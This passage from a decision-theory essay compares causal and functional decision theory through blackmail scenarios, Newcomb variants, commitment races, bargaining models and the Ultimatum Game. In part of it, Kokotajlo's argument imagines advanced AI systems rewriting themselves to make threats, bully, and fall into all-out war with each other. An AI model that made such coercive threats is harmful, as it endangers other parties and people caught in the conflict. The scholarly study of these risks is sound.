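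A CDT agent that learns of the virus treats its release as fixed. Paying costs $100 million and refusing costs $150 million, so the agent pays. The researcher can work this out from the agent's code, and therefore releases the virus and collects the money. An agent that would refuse loses nothing, because the researcher foresees the refusal and doesn't release the virus.

If a CDT agent had the chance before the researcher took its code, it would bind itself to refuse, for the same reason that it would hire the assistant before Omega's scan. If the agent were certain that it would meet such a researcher, binding itself would be worth up to $100 million to it.

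Refusing is not always the best policy if the researcher makes mistakes. Let e be the probability that the researcher wrongly expects a refuser to pay, and suppose that someone who would pay always receives the threat. The refuser then loses e × $150 million on average and the payer loses $100 million, so refusing is better as long as e is below two thirds. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar case, Mechanical Blackmail, in which the demand is $1,000 and the threatened loss is $1,000,000, so refusing is better only if the error rate is below 0.1%. At an error rate of 0.09%, a refuser loses $900 on average, so an FDT agent refuses, even with the letter in its hand, when it knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusing will cost it the million. At any error rate above 0.1%, it pays. FDT is therefore not a blanket rule against paying blackmailers, and a careless enough blackmailer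 can get money out of an FDT agent by backing a small demand with a large threat.

### Retro Blackmail

In the other case the amounts are the same, but the researcher has a copy of the agent's original code. After the researcher gets the copy, but before deciding about the virus, the agent can rewrite itself to refuse. The researcher knows this, and so has to work out whether a program that started with this code would make that change.

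It would clearly be good for the agent to be the sort of program that takes the chance. The researcher would see this in the original code and leave the virus alone. A CDT agent nevertheless declines the rewrite, by the following steps:

1. The researcher's decision depends on what the copy would do if it had the same chance to rewrite itself.
2. Nothing the agent does now can causally affect what the copy does.
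3. If the copy accepts the rewrite, the researcher makes no threat, and the agent loses nothing whether it accepts or declines.
4. If the copy declines, the researcher releases the virus whatever the agent does. An agent that declined will then pay $100 million, while an agent that accepted will refuse and lose $150 million.
5. Accepting is therefore never better than declining, and it may be $50 million worse.

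| Agent's loss | The copy accepts | The copy declines |
|---|---|---|
| The agent accepts | $0 | $150 million |
| The agent declines | $0 | $100 million |

Let c be the probability that the copy declines. The agent then expects the rewrite to cost it c × $50 million. If it thinks the copy is equally likely to accept or decline, it would pay up to $25 million to avoid the rewrite. But an agent that knows how it reasons will expect the copy to reason the same way, so c will be close to 1. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that an agent certain that its copy would decline would pay $49 million to stop the rewrite. It would then also pay the blackmailer, for a total loss of $149 million, which it regards as $1 million better than letting the rewrite happen.

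It makes no difference if the offer comes before the researcher has obtained anything, because the researcher will obtain the original code, which was complete before the agent first ran. In the earlier two-box example, a rewrite at 7am came in time for a scan at 8am, but here no rewrite the agent makes can affect the forecast. A CDT agent would pay to have all the old copies of its code deleted, if it could, because deleting them would causally prevent the forecast, but it sees no point in becoming a program that refuses.

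An FDT agent grants the first two steps, but it reasons, as it would in the Prisoner's Dilemma, that it and its copy run the same procedure, so both will accept or both will decline. It therefore compares only the upper left and lower right corners of the table, where the losses are zero and $100 million, and it accepts. In practice it would not need the rewrite, because it would refuse to pay anyway and the researcher could see that in its original code.

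Soares and Fallenstein use the case to argue that designers of artificial agents still need to settle on a decision theory, because an intelligent system would not fully repair its own. A system that starts out with CDT will repair many of its flaws, but it will remain vulnerable to blackmail by anyone who obtains its original code.

### Two ingredients of functional decision theory

FDT departs from CDT both in choosing whole policies and in counting logical dependence. The two blackmail cases separate these ingredients.

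Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of CDT that chooses policies by their causal effects, which is enough to solve Counterfactual Blackmail. The best policy is to refuse if the virus appears, so the agent refuses when it sees the virus. But this agent still pays in Retro Blackmail, because choosing a policy, like choosing an act, cannot affect the old copy. Binding lets a CDT agent hold to a policy, but the agent still ignores logical dependence because it chooses what to bind itself to by causal effects alone.

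Policy choice and logical dependence also have separate histories. The philosopher David Gauthier argued in the 1990s that agents should decide by choosing among global policies. Yudkowsky and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn independently arrived at the idea that an agent should treat itself as determining the output of its decision procedure. The computer scientist Wei Dai combined the two ideas in 2009 in his updateless decision theory, which belongs to the same family as FDT.

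MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, make the distinction exact. An ordinary causal diagram has a node for each event and arrows from causes to effects. A mechanised diagram adds a second node for each event, which determines how that event responds to its causes. For a decision, this second node is the agent's decision rule. Let D be the act, D̃ the rule behind it, and U the agent's utility. The expression do(X = x) means setting a node X to the value x by hand, cutting the arrows that lead into it, and recomputing only what lies downstream. Each theory tells the agent to maximize an expected value:

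CDT: E[ U | do(D = d), what the agent has observed ]

Policy-choosing CDT: E[ U | do(D̃ = d̃) ], in a diagram of physical causes

FDT: E[ U | do(D̃ = d̃) ], in a diagram that includes logical dependence

In a causal graph of Newcomb's problem, the agent's rule affects both its act and, through the predictor, the forecast. A CDT agent evaluates its options by intervening on the act, which cuts the act off from the rule and leaves the forecast unchanged, so it takes both boxes. Intervening on the rule changes the forecast too, so a CDT agent that chooses policies takes one box, as an FDT agent does.

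Policy-choosing CDT and FDT use the same formula and differ only in their diagrams. MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a Prisoner's Dilemma between two agents that have the same source code. In the physical diagram, the code is a common cause of both agents' rules. Setting one agent's rule by hand means changing how the code compiles (turns into a running program) on one machine without affecting the other, so policy-choosing CDT has the agent defect. In the logical diagram, setting the rule means changing how that code compiles everywhere. An arrow therefore runs from the agent's rule to its twin's, so FDT has the agent cooperate.

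MacDermott and colleagues do not analyse Retro Blackmail, but it has the same structure, with the researcher's copy in the place of the twin. Its physical diagram has two branches:

Original code → agent's rule → agent's response to a threat

Original code → copy's rule → researcher's forecast → threat or no threat

Changing the agent's rule by hand affects nothing on the lower branch, so a policy-choosing CDT agent keeps its rule of paying. FDT adds a logical arrow from the agent's rule to the copy's. In Counterfactual Blackmail, the researcher examines the rule the agent is actually running, so a physical arrow already runs from that rule to the forecast and no logical arrow is needed.

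An agent can also take logical dependence into account without choosing policies. MacDermott and colleagues define a decision theory that does this, and find that its followers cooperate with a twin in the Prisoner's Dilemma but take both boxes in Newcomb's problem when both are transparent. Policy-choosing CDT does the opposite in both cases. In the blackmail case, an agent of this kind would accept the protective rewrite if the offer came before any threat, since it would expect its copy to accept too. But if the virus had already been released, it would take that as given and pay.

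This case also raises the open problem of how to find out what logically depends on what. In principle, one can discover the effects of acts by assigning them at random to many similar agents, and doing the same with rules gives a policy-choosing CDT agent the information it needs. MacDermott and colleagues know of no experiment that would provide the information FDT needs. Suppose somebody ran the experiment on victims of Retro Blackmail, assigning some to pay and others to refuse after the researcher had copied their original code. The refusers would receive just as many threats as the payers and lose more money. A causal decision theorist could fairly cite this as evidence for declining the rewrite. A defender of FDT would answer that an agent that decides to refuse by its own reasoning differs from one that an experimenter has altered, because the copy shares the reasoning but not the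 alteration. This seems right, but the experiment cannot test it, because it is a claim about what would follow from a different output.

### How the four kinds of agent compare

The table below uses the times given earlier for Newcomb's problem. The policy-choosing CDT agent has chosen policies since it first ran, some time before 6am, and Son-of-CDT has existed since 7am. In Counterfactual Blackmail, the researcher takes the agent's current code after 7am.

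| | Newcomb, scan at 8am | Newcomb, scan at 6am | Counterfactual Blackmail | Retro Blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT, never bound | takes both | takes both | pays | pays |
| Policy-choosing CDT | takes one | takes one | refuses | pays |
| Son-of-CDT | takes one | takes both | refuses | pays |
| FDT | takes one | takes one | refuses | refuses |

When Omega scans at 6am, the policy-choosing CDT agent does better than Son-of-CDT because Omega scans the rule that agent has been running since it started, while Son-of-CDT got its rule an hour after the scan. This advantage doesn't help in Retro Blackmail, where the researcher's information dates from before the agent started running.

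These verdicts depend on which physical thing counts as the agent's rule. If the researcher in Counterfactual Blackmail compiled a fresh copy from the agent's source files instead of inspecting the running program, the diagram would have two branches again, and a strict policy-choosing CDT agent would pay, while an FDT agent would refuse in either case.

### Binding at the earliest possible moment

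Each of these failures comes from binding too late. One possible fix is to have the agent act as it would have wanted to be bound at the earliest possible moment, even if that moment came before it existed. Under this rule, the victim of Retro Blackmail refuses, because it would have wanted to be bound to refuse before anyone wrote its original code. A binding that early would have shaped the code, the researcher's copy and the forecast. The agent also takes one box after a 6am scan and cooperates with a clone made at 6am. The program on Earth cooperates with the one near Neptune, since both came from a single disk.

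A CDT agent would never adopt this rule, because doing so, like the protective rewrite, would bring an expected loss of up to $50 million and no causal benefit. But a designer could build the rule in from the start, and a person who was never strictly a CDT agent could decide to follow it.

It is less clear that the rule avoids the need for logical dependence. The agent has to work out what an imaginary binding would have influenced before the agent existed. If the binding changes the original code, everything copied from that code changes too, and the reasoning is causal. But if the agent assumes that binding "itself" also binds anything else that reasons as it does, it is already taking logical dependence into account.

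The rule of earliest binding and FDT recommend different actions when the similarity has no common origin. Suppose two civilizations, too far apart to exchange signals, each write a program, and the programs happen to be identical. The programs later meet, inspect each other's code, and play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Neither program's history influenced the other's, so binding one of them earlier, no matter how early, would not have affected its opponent. Both programs therefore defect and get 1 each under the rule of earliest binding, while under FDT both cooperate and get 2 each.

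The example shows that early binding and FDT are different theories, though nobody expects the scenario to happen. In practice, nearly all copies of a program come from a common source, and in those cases the two theories would agree.

### The possibility of being the simulation

A CDT agent may also be able to avoid the blackmail by reasoning, as it could with Omega's boxes, that it might be the predictor's simulation. If the researcher makes the forecast by running the original code, a simulated copy that accepts the rewrite would cause the researcher to leave the real agent alone.

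Suppose, as before, that the agent cannot tell whether it is the real agent or the simulated copy, that it cares about the real agent's money, and that the simulation stops once the copy has accepted or declined. Let z again be the probability that it is the copy. If the agent expects to decline in either role, accepting as the copy saves the real agent $100 million, while accepting as the real agent costs an extra $50 million. Accepting is better if z is more than one third. If z is one half, accepting gains the real agent $25 million on average. A CDT agent with these beliefs accepts the rewrite for purely causal reasons and escapes the blackmail.

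Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, investigate how far this kind of reply extends. They measure it against the policy that would look best in advance to someone who treats the policy as evidence about what predictors will do. Imperfect predictors are harder to handle than perfect ones. If Omega is right 75% of the time, one can picture it tossing a coin, filling the box at random on heads, and simulating the agent on tails. Under a view called thirding, the agent assigns probability in proportion to the expected number of agents in each position, so it has a one-third chance of being the simulation. Under a rival view, halfing, the coin stays at 50–50 and the probability of tails is split equally between the real agent and the simulation, which gives one quarter.

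Cooper and colleagues use a generalized form of thirding to prove that the reply works for a wide class of problems. Whenever the predictor's behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's probability of choosing each act, there are beliefs about being simulated under which a CDT agent that expects to follow the best policy sees no causal gain in departing from it. They suggest that the predictor need not literally run a simulation, because an agent might identify with any process bound to behave as it does, even a prediction in somebody's head.

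The theorem does not guarantee that the agent will settle on the best policy when others are also stable. For example, suppose the researcher in Retro Blackmail simulates the agent in 30% of cases and tosses a fair coin in the rest, and so is right only 65% of the time. Programs that accept the rewrite lose $52.5 million on average, and programs that decline lose $65 million, so accepting is the better policy. Under thirding, the agent assigns a probability of 3 in 13 to being the simulation. If it expects to accept, accepting looks better by about $21 million, but if it expects to decline, declining looks better by about $2 million. An agent that starts out expecting to decline can therefore remain open to blackmail, even if its beliefs about simulations are right.

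The smoothness requirement also matters, because Cooper and colleagues show that if a predictor's behaviour can jump, then in some problems no reasonable beliefs of this kind lead a CDT agent to the best policy. Beliefs are reasonable here, roughly, if the agent takes seriously the possibility of being any exact copy that might exist and gives no weight to situations that cannot arise. A cautious blackmailer's behaviour could easily jump. If the agent can randomize, the researcher might read the probability of payment from the code and release the virus only if it exceeds 95%. The reply may still succeed in this case, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

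A prediction need not involve running the agent. Cooper and colleagues mention a predictor who forecasts the agent's choice from its DNA at birth. A CDT agent deliberating at any time after its birth would still plan to take both boxes, because no plan it makes can change its DNA. Their point is about planning in advance, but it suggests a limit to the simulation reply. Reading an agent's DNA does not create a second agent who deliberates about boxes, so the real agent has no reason to think it might be such an agent. It could still identify with the prediction, as they propose for predictions in general, but this is hard to distinguish from counting logical dependence under another name.

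## Precommitment races between causal agents

In both blackmail cases, only the victim considered binding itself, while the researcher acted on a forecast. In many disputes, either side can commit. When both sides follow CDT, they are in a precommitment race, or commitment race, in which each gains by committing before it learns of the other's commitment, though both may lose if both commit.

Races arise because a CDT agent treats its own commitments differently from other agents' commitments. It takes an opponent's existing commitment as fixed and usually gives way, as it did with the virus. But if the agent can commit where the opponent will see it, it counts the opponent's giving way as a gain, because committing causes it. When two such agents meet, each therefore wants to commit before it learns that the other has.

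### Winning by giving up a choice

The tactic is older than Newcomb's problem. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. Announcing a limit of $16,000 achieves little, because the seller knows the buyer would rather pay $19,000 than lose the house. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

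The essay became part of Schelling's book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), and its main lesson is that giving up an option can win a bargain. This tactic works only if the other side sees the commitment in time and cannot undo it. The seller could try to undo the bet by offering the third party a small sum to release the buyer, since the third party will get nothing if the house sells for $16,000. The buyer therefore needs a third party whom the seller would find hard to reach.

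Schelling then imagines a society in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If each side knows the other's true limit, whoever makes the first firm offer wins. But suppose the two sides bargain by letter, and an oath binds its writer on signing. The buyer may sign an oath to pay no more than $16,000 while the seller's oath to accept no less than $19,000 is already in the post. The sale then fails, although both sides would have preferred any price in between.

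In this society, an agent can benefit from being unreachable. If the buyer knows that the seller cannot receive letters, he knows that swearing an oath cannot deter the seller from swearing one too, and that he can prevent a deadlock only by not swearing. The seller benefits only if the buyer knows the seller is unreachable before he swears. Once the buyer has sworn, the seller's ignorance of the oath just makes a deadlock more likely.

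Schelling half-seriously applies the idea to traffic. Right of way might go to the first driver to be fully and visibly insured against every kind of accident, since that driver has no reason left to avoid one. The other driver cannot then get the same insurance, because no company would sell it.

### Chicken with a chance to bind

Two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Game theorists call this game Chicken. The payoffs to either driver are these:

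| | The other swerves | The other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| The driver swerves | 0 | −1 |
| The driver goes straight | 1 | −10 |

Now add an earlier stage in which each driver may lock the steering wheel, and so bind itself to go straight, without seeing whether the other is doing the same. The drivers then look across. One that is free and sees a locked wheel will swerve, since −1 is better than −10. If neither has locked the wheel, suppose that custom has them both swerve, so each gets 0. (The custom is a generous assumption, because each would gain by going straight against a driver who swerves. It keeps the harm done by binding separate from the harm in the game itself.)

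Let b be the probability that the other driver binds itself.

Binding: (1 − b) × 1 + b × (−10) = 1 − 11b

Staying free: (1 − b) × 0 + b × (−1) = −b

A driver does better by binding when b is below 0.1 and by staying free when b is above 0.1. In the symmetric equilibrium, where both drivers follow the same strategy and neither could gain by changing it alone, each binds with probability 0.1. Both are then free 81% of the time, exactly one is bound 18% of the time, and they crash 1% of the time. Each driver's expected payoff is −0.1, compared with 0 if neither ever bound. The crashes account for all of this loss, because a driver wins 1 from one-sided binding as often as it loses 1. Mutual restraint is still not stable between CDT agents, because a driver gains 1 by binding against one who never binds.

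There are also two asymmetric equilibria, in which one driver always binds and the other never does. Each driver prefers the one in which it binds. If one driver can visibly lock its wheel before the other decides, it secures its preferred equilibrium and gets 1, while the other gets −1. Going first instead of second is therefore worth 2, which is twenty times what each driver loses on average when they bind without seeing each other's choice.

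In this equilibrium, a worse crash makes the race less dangerous because each driver is less likely to bind. If a crash means a loss of C instead of 10, each driver binds with probability 1/C by the same calculation.

| Payoff from a crash | Chance that each driver binds | Chance of a crash | What each driver expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 50% | 25% | −0.5 |
| −10 | 10% | 1% | −0.1 |
| −100 | 1% | 0.01% | −0.01 |

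The reassurance depends on each driver knowing how likely the other is to bind. Suppose crashing has a payoff of −10 and each driver puts b at 0.05. Each then expects 0.45 from binding and −0.05 from staying free, so both bind and crash every time. Agents that commit before they know much about each other could easily make this kind of mistake.

### Who counts as first

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that commitment races push agents to commit while they still know little. He considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options arose, even if someone created them out of malice. CDT agents fit this description. He calls such agents bullies, because they will threaten anyone they expect to yield without retaliating, and cowards, because they yield to credible threats themselves.

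Concern for reputation usually restrains both tendencies. A child who calculates consequences will still refuse to hand over lunch money if handing it over would invite more bullying. Kokotajlo thinks this restraint can fail when the stakes are high enough or the effects on reputation small enough. The agent that commits first can then largely control what the other does.

Who commits "first" depends on which commitments each agent has learned of by the time it chooses, not on clock time. Suppose one driver must decide on Monday whether to lock its wheel, and the other will lock its own on Friday without finding out what happened on Monday. If the Monday driver is good at predicting people, it will work out that the Friday driver will lock its wheel regardless, so its best reply is to stay free and swerve. The Friday driver wins despite committing four days later, because it knows less about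 the other driver's choice.

Knowledge can therefore hurt the agent that has it, but only indirectly. Once the other driver has locked its wheel, a driver that looks before deciding gets −1, while one that binds itself without looking gets −10, so looking is better. But if the other driver knows in advance that the first driver will look, and will stay free on seeing a locked wheel, it can lock its wheel safely. A driver known to bind itself without looking would have discouraged it. A CDT agent deciding whether to look treats the other driver's choice as fixed, so it looks. The 7am agent in the earlier example would likewise pay to learn when Omega's scan took place, even though agents that find out do worse on average.

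A program can learn of another program's commitment by reasoning, much as it could by observing it. If it thinks long enough about game theory, or about what other programs will do, it may discover that one of them is committed to an aggressive demand, and it will then give way. Kokotajlo adds that going updateless is like making a great many commitments at once. Building Son-of-CDT is a commitment of this kind. Others may be predicting the builder's thoughts before it commits, which gives it a reason to stop thinking early.

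Kokotajlo argues that even agents capable of seeing the danger and choosing better commitments would tend to commit sooner than is good for them as a group, and before they are as wise as they will later become. They would weigh the value of further thought against the private advantage of committing early. All of them would be better off if everybody waited and learned more, but each gains by committing a little sooner than the rest. This seems right when others will see or predict the commitment, but it has less force otherwise, because a commitment that nobody sees or predicts cannot make anybody give way.

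### Two ideas of a fair split

Commitment races can lead to conflict even when the agents aren't greedy. In Kokotajlo's example, two advanced AI systems think for a while about commitment races and then rewrite themselves to resist bullies and punish them heavily. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. They meet many years later and end up in all-out war.

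Both solutions are reasonable accounts of a fair bargain. The Nash solution is the split that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. Suppose two agents must divide $100, or get nothing if they disagree, and one of them has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution gives each of them $50, since 50 × 50 is the largest possible product. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each two thirds of its maximum, which is $66.67 for the agent that could use all $100 and $33.33 for the other.

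If the agent that could use everything is bound to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and the other is bound to the Nash solution, their demands add up to $116.67. Each sees the other as a bully and carries out its punishment. If each had been bound to the other's solution instead, they would have asked for $50 and $33.33, leaving $16.67 unclaimed. Two agents with fixed and different ideas of fairness would probably sometimes demand too much and sometimes leave money unclaimed if they bargained often enough.

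Both agents in this story act reasonably by their own standards, and both have sensible reasons to fear bullies. They end up at war because each fixed the details of its commitment before learning what the other considered a fair demand. A commitment that takes the other side's commitments into account might avoid the war, so it is one of the main remedies people have proposed.

### Bargains in which commitments can fail

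Economists have studied races of this sort mostly in bargaining, where a commitment may turn out not to hold. *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford 1982) formalized Schelling's idea. Two bargainers decide at the same time whether to attempt a commitment and how much to demand. Each can then see the other's demand. If the demands are incompatible, each bargainer privately learns how much they would lose by backing down, then decides whether to do so. If both stand firm, they reach no agreement and the surplus is lost.

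*Bargaining with uncertain commitment* (Dutta 2011) reproduces the main result in a simpler version that is easy to illustrate with numbers. Suppose two bargainers are dividing a surplus of $100. Each independently has a 20% chance of finding it prohibitively costly to back down; otherwise, backing down costs nothing. If both back down, each accepts the other's offer and they share whatever remains.

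Suppose both plan to demand $50, and one of them considers demanding $60 instead. These are the possible results for the one that asks for more:

| What happens | Probability | Its share |
|---|---|---|
| It stands firm and the other backs down | 16% | $60 |
| It backs down and the other stands firm | 16% | $50 |
| Both back down | 64% | $55 |
| Both stand firm | 4% | $0 |

A bargainer who alone departs from the even split expects $52.80, so the even split is not stable. The other bargainer has the same incentive. If both demand $60, which is an equilibrium, they disagree 4% of the time and each expects $48.

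Dutta proves that in this version every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement if there is less than a one-half chance that the penalty for backing down is too high to accept. A bargainer who can nearly always retreat usually loses nothing by making an aggressive demand. As in Crawford's original, equilibria without disagreement typically exist when the chance is high. Two bargainers who know that they will probably be unable to retreat have more reason to be careful about what they demand.

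Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008) found a more pessimistic result. In their model, as Dutta describes it, there is no private information about costs, and a commitment device works with a fixed probability and otherwise forces its user to back down. Each bargainer attempts to commit to the highest possible demand, so if each device works half the time, they disagree in a quarter of cases. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* notes that the result concerns commitments that the parties can attempt only before negotiations begin.

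Neither side holds back, because a bargainer has nothing to lose by trying to commit when the other side is trying to commit to all $100. If the other side's device works, the bargainer gets nothing whether it yields or fights. If that device fails, the bargainer's own attempt may win everything. In Chicken, players show some restraint because crashing is much worse than swerving, but here yielding is just as bad as a deadlock. Dutta doubts one part of this model, since it is hard to see why a failed commitment would force a bargainer to back down even when its opponent was backing down too.

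Dutta's own version is more hopeful. Disagreement disappears if the cost of backing down is the same for both sides and can take any value over a wide range, and if both sides learn it with only a small error after making their demands. A bargainer that demands $90 leaves its opponent only $10 for conceding, so the opponent is more likely to stand firm. This gives each side a reason to demand less, but it depends on the possibility that conceding will be costly but still an option. A program can remove that possibility, at least on its own side, by rewriting itself so that it never concedes.

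### Sending a delegate

Hiring someone with different incentives to act in one's place is a close economic counterpart to building a successor. Schelling observed that a bargaining agent whose instructions nobody can change may get better terms than the person who sent him could.

*Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) studies owners who write contracts for managers, who then compete with the managers of other firms. An owner who cares only about profit will generally not pay the manager to maximize profit. For example, suppose two firms make the same product at a cost of $12 a unit, and the price in dollars is 24 minus the total number of units they make. If both owners set output themselves, each makes 4 units and earns $16. If one owner instead pays a manager partly by sales, so that the manager behaves as if a unit cost only $9, the manager makes 6 units. The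 rival sees that it faces an aggressive manager and cuts back to 3.

| | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both owners set output | $16 | $16 |
| Only the first owner hires a sales-driven manager | $18 | $9 |
| Both owners hire sales-driven managers | $11.52 | $11.52 |

The figures leave out the managers' pay. In the last row, each manager behaves as if a unit cost $9.60, which is the best contract for each owner given the other's. An owner who refused to do the same while the rival kept that contract would earn only $10.24. Both owners therefore build a more aggressive successor, and both earn less than if neither had.

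Commitment can also soften competition. When firms compete on price and sell somewhat different products, Fershtman and Judd find that owners reward managers less than the firm's marginal profit. A manager known to be slow to cut prices gives the rival a reason to keep its own prices up. Whether a race makes things worse therefore depends on how opponents respond to aggression. In Chicken and the output example, the race is harmful because opponents retreat.

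Fershtman and Judd's owners gain because the rival knows the contract. If the rival cannot see it, the advantage may vanish. Suppose the rival still expects the aggressive manager to make 6 units, and so makes 3. The first owner could then raise the profit from $18 to $20.25 by secretly rewriting the contract so that the manager makes 4.5 units. The rival can foresee this, so it has no good reason to expect 6 units, and both firms return to making 4.

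Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, states that unobservable contracts cannot change a game's Nash equilibrium outcomes (those in which neither side would gain by changing its strategy alone) under two conditions. Everyone must know that some contract solves the ordinary problems of employing an agent, and that the agent and the employer have the same preferences about income and effort. Katz thinks these conditions will typically fail. When they do, a contract written only to motivate an agent or share risk can also commit the agent, even though outsiders never see it.

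A similar problem arises when the observer sees the commitment slightly inaccurately. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, finds that even a small amount of error removes the advantage of moving first. Suppose that, in the same market, one firm sets its output first and the other gets a reading of it that is nearly always right but could mistakenly show any amount. If both expect the first firm to make 6 units, the second firm will dismiss any other reading as an error and make 3 units anyway. The first firm can then earn more by switching to 4.5 units, so the expectation of 6 can't last. The only stable outcome is for each firm to make 4 units.

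Observation error has a different effect in Chicken, because one driver going straight while the other swerves is already an equilibrium without any commitment. When the view is poor, there is still an equilibrium in which the driver who can bind first goes straight and the other swerves. But there is also one in which the driver who can bind first swerves, because the other is sure that it will and would dismiss the sight of a locked wheel as a mistake. Binding first then no longer guarantees a win, and the result depends on what the drivers expected beforehand.

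It seems too strong to conclude from Bagwell's result that any error in observing the first player's move destroys the value of commitment. *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* shows that the result depends on ruling out randomized strategies. If they are allowed, the game Bagwell analysed always has an equilibrium close to the one with perfect observation, provided the error is small. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports an experiment with four versions of a similar game, which differed in how accurately the second player could see the first player's move. Experienced players did not behave as Bagwell predicted.

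Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, find that in many standard games, a small cost of observing the first move makes equilibrium payoffs the same as if the move were invisible. An observer who already expects a certain commitment has no reason to check it, and if nobody checks, the first mover has no reason to keep to it.

A CDT agent gains by building an aggressive successor only if its opponents can learn what the successor will do and the agent expects them to look. A program that publishes its code comes close to meeting the first requirement, though a rival may need a lot of computation to analyse long code. A CDT agent would have less reason to race against an opponent who merely guesses what the successor will do.

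Opponents may also learn something from the mere fact that a successor exists. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, give an example in which one player makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to another. A low offer, if accepted, gives the proposer $5 and the responder $1, while a high offer reverses these amounts. Rejection leaves both with nothing. The responder would accept the low offer, so that is what the proposer makes. (In this setting, the Ultimatum Game, an FDT agent may be able to hold out for more without a delegate.)

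In a variant of the game, the responder can hire a delegate whose pay depends on rejecting low offers and accepting high ones. If the proposer can read the contract, it makes the high offer, and the responder gains as long as the delegate costs less than $4. If the proposer can see the delegate but not the contract, there are two kinds of equilibrium. In one, the responder hires nobody, because the proposer would think any delegate had at least a one-in-five chance of accepting the low offer. The low offer would then be worth trying, since a one-in-five chance of $5 is worth as much as the certain $1 from the high offer. In the other, the proposer is at least 80% sure that the delegate would reject the low offer, so it makes the high one.

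Koçkesen and Ok argue that the second assumption is more reasonable, since nobody would pay for a delegate who accepts what the responder would have accepted anyway. Their argument goes beyond Katz's result because players in Katz's model cannot visibly choose to have no delegate. The same inference might apply to successors. A rival that sees an agent go to the trouble of replacing itself could reasonably suspect that the successor is less willing to concede, even if the rival cannot read the successor's code.

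### Why threats are rare among people

With advanced AI systems in mind, Kokotajlo considers the objection that the danger of precommitment races is exaggerated. If committing first is so profitable, we might expect people to do it constantly, yet brutal threats and costly fights are fairly uncommon in most societies today. Kokotajlo has several replies.

Kokotajlo mostly points to differences between people and programs. A program could make a devastating commitment by altering its code, whereas people cannot usually summon lifelong resolve at will. It could also make the commitment credible more easily, particularly to anyone able to predict its behavior. Some artificial agents might be harder to retaliate against than any human bully. They might also care less about their reputation if they don't believe that many other powerful agents are around to exploit a show of weakness. Kokotajlo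 adds that people do make terrible threats and fight, especially where no authority prevents it, and that we should want artificial agents to do better than we do.

Schelling's essay supports the first two replies. He thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to commit themselves. They can try to stake their reputations, stir up public opinion or hand matters to a representative, but most of these methods are unreliable or only occasionally available. If that is the main reason people seldom race to commit, we can learn little from their record about agents that can bind themselves whenever they like.

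There is some evidence that people hold back somewhat in bargaining even when they can commit. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlass and Miettinen (2025) gave people credible commitments to use before an ultimatum game. Responders exploited them, but less than theory predicts. A responder who alone could commit had the same incentives as a proposer in an ordinary ultimatum game, yet responders' commitments were less aggressive than proposers' offers.

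This weakens the claim that better means of commitment would be enough to make people behave like the agents in Kokotajlo's argument. It is less reassuring about CDT agents in general. A CDT agent can value fairness or dislike making threats, which would change its payoffs in these games, but one that cared only about its own share would have no such reason to hold back. Kokotajlo is not certain that races will be a serious problem, and he worries mainly about agents whose restraint depends on what they expect others to do in return.

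## The argument that the successor inherits the losing position

When two CDT agents race to commit, either of them may win. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a CDT agent always loses such races to an FDT agent, and that every successor it builds will lose them too. He made the argument in 2018, in an online exchange with Michael Cohen, a researcher in AI safety. Cohen put the chance above 99% that a superintelligent AI with the right goals would turn out well even if it began with CDT. If it found a better way of deciding, he thought, it could hand over control to an agent that decided that way. Yudkowsky replied that a CDT agent would never see a reason to make the change that mattered most, and his example was the Ultimatum Game. (He spoke of logical decision theories in general.)

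### The Ultimatum Game between an FDT agent and a CDT agent

Two players have one chance to divide $10. The Proposer offers a split, and the Responder accepts or refuses it. If the Responder refuses, both get nothing. The game is a simple model of any deal in which neither side can trade with anyone else. Arbital gives the example of a used car that is worth $5,000 to the only seller in town and $8,000 to the only buyer. A sale creates a gain of $3,000, and the price determines how they share it.

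A CDT Responder accepts any positive offer, because by the time the offer arrives, refusing can only lose money. A Proposer that knows this will offer $1 if offers come in whole dollars. According to the reference entry *ultimatum game*, among people, Responders almost always accept $5 but refuse more often as the offer shrinks, and 85% of Proposers offer at least $4.

The same entry describes what happens when one player follows FDT, the other follows CDT, and each knows how the other decides. If the FDT agent is the Proposer, it first looks for an offer that would bring it all $10 and finds none. It then looks for one that would bring it $9, and can prove that the CDT Responder will accept the remaining $1.

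If the FDT agent is the Responder, it chooses to refuse every offer below $9, because the CDT Proposer will foresee the refusals and offer $9. The FDT agent therefore gets $9 in either role. If the players can divide the money to the cent, it gets $9.99, the figure Yudkowsky uses. In the used-car market, an FDT buyer who got 99.9% of the gain would pay $5,003.

The FDT agent can win with a simple strategy. Arbital remarks that a Responder might want to look like a rock with "Reject all under $9" written on it. A CDT Proposer would offer $9 to the rock too, because it takes the other side's policy as given and makes the best reply. *Ultimatum game* warns that anyone who gives in to such a simple machine gives others a reason to turn themselves into one. The entry suggests offering the machine $9 no more than 55% of the time, so that it averages at most $4.95, less than the $5 it would get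 from an even split. This applies only to machines that somebody designed, since refusing a poor harvest, for example, would not deter anyone. A CDT Proposer that meets the machine only once cannot follow this advice, because withholding the $9 would lose it a dollar and could no longer affect the machine's design.

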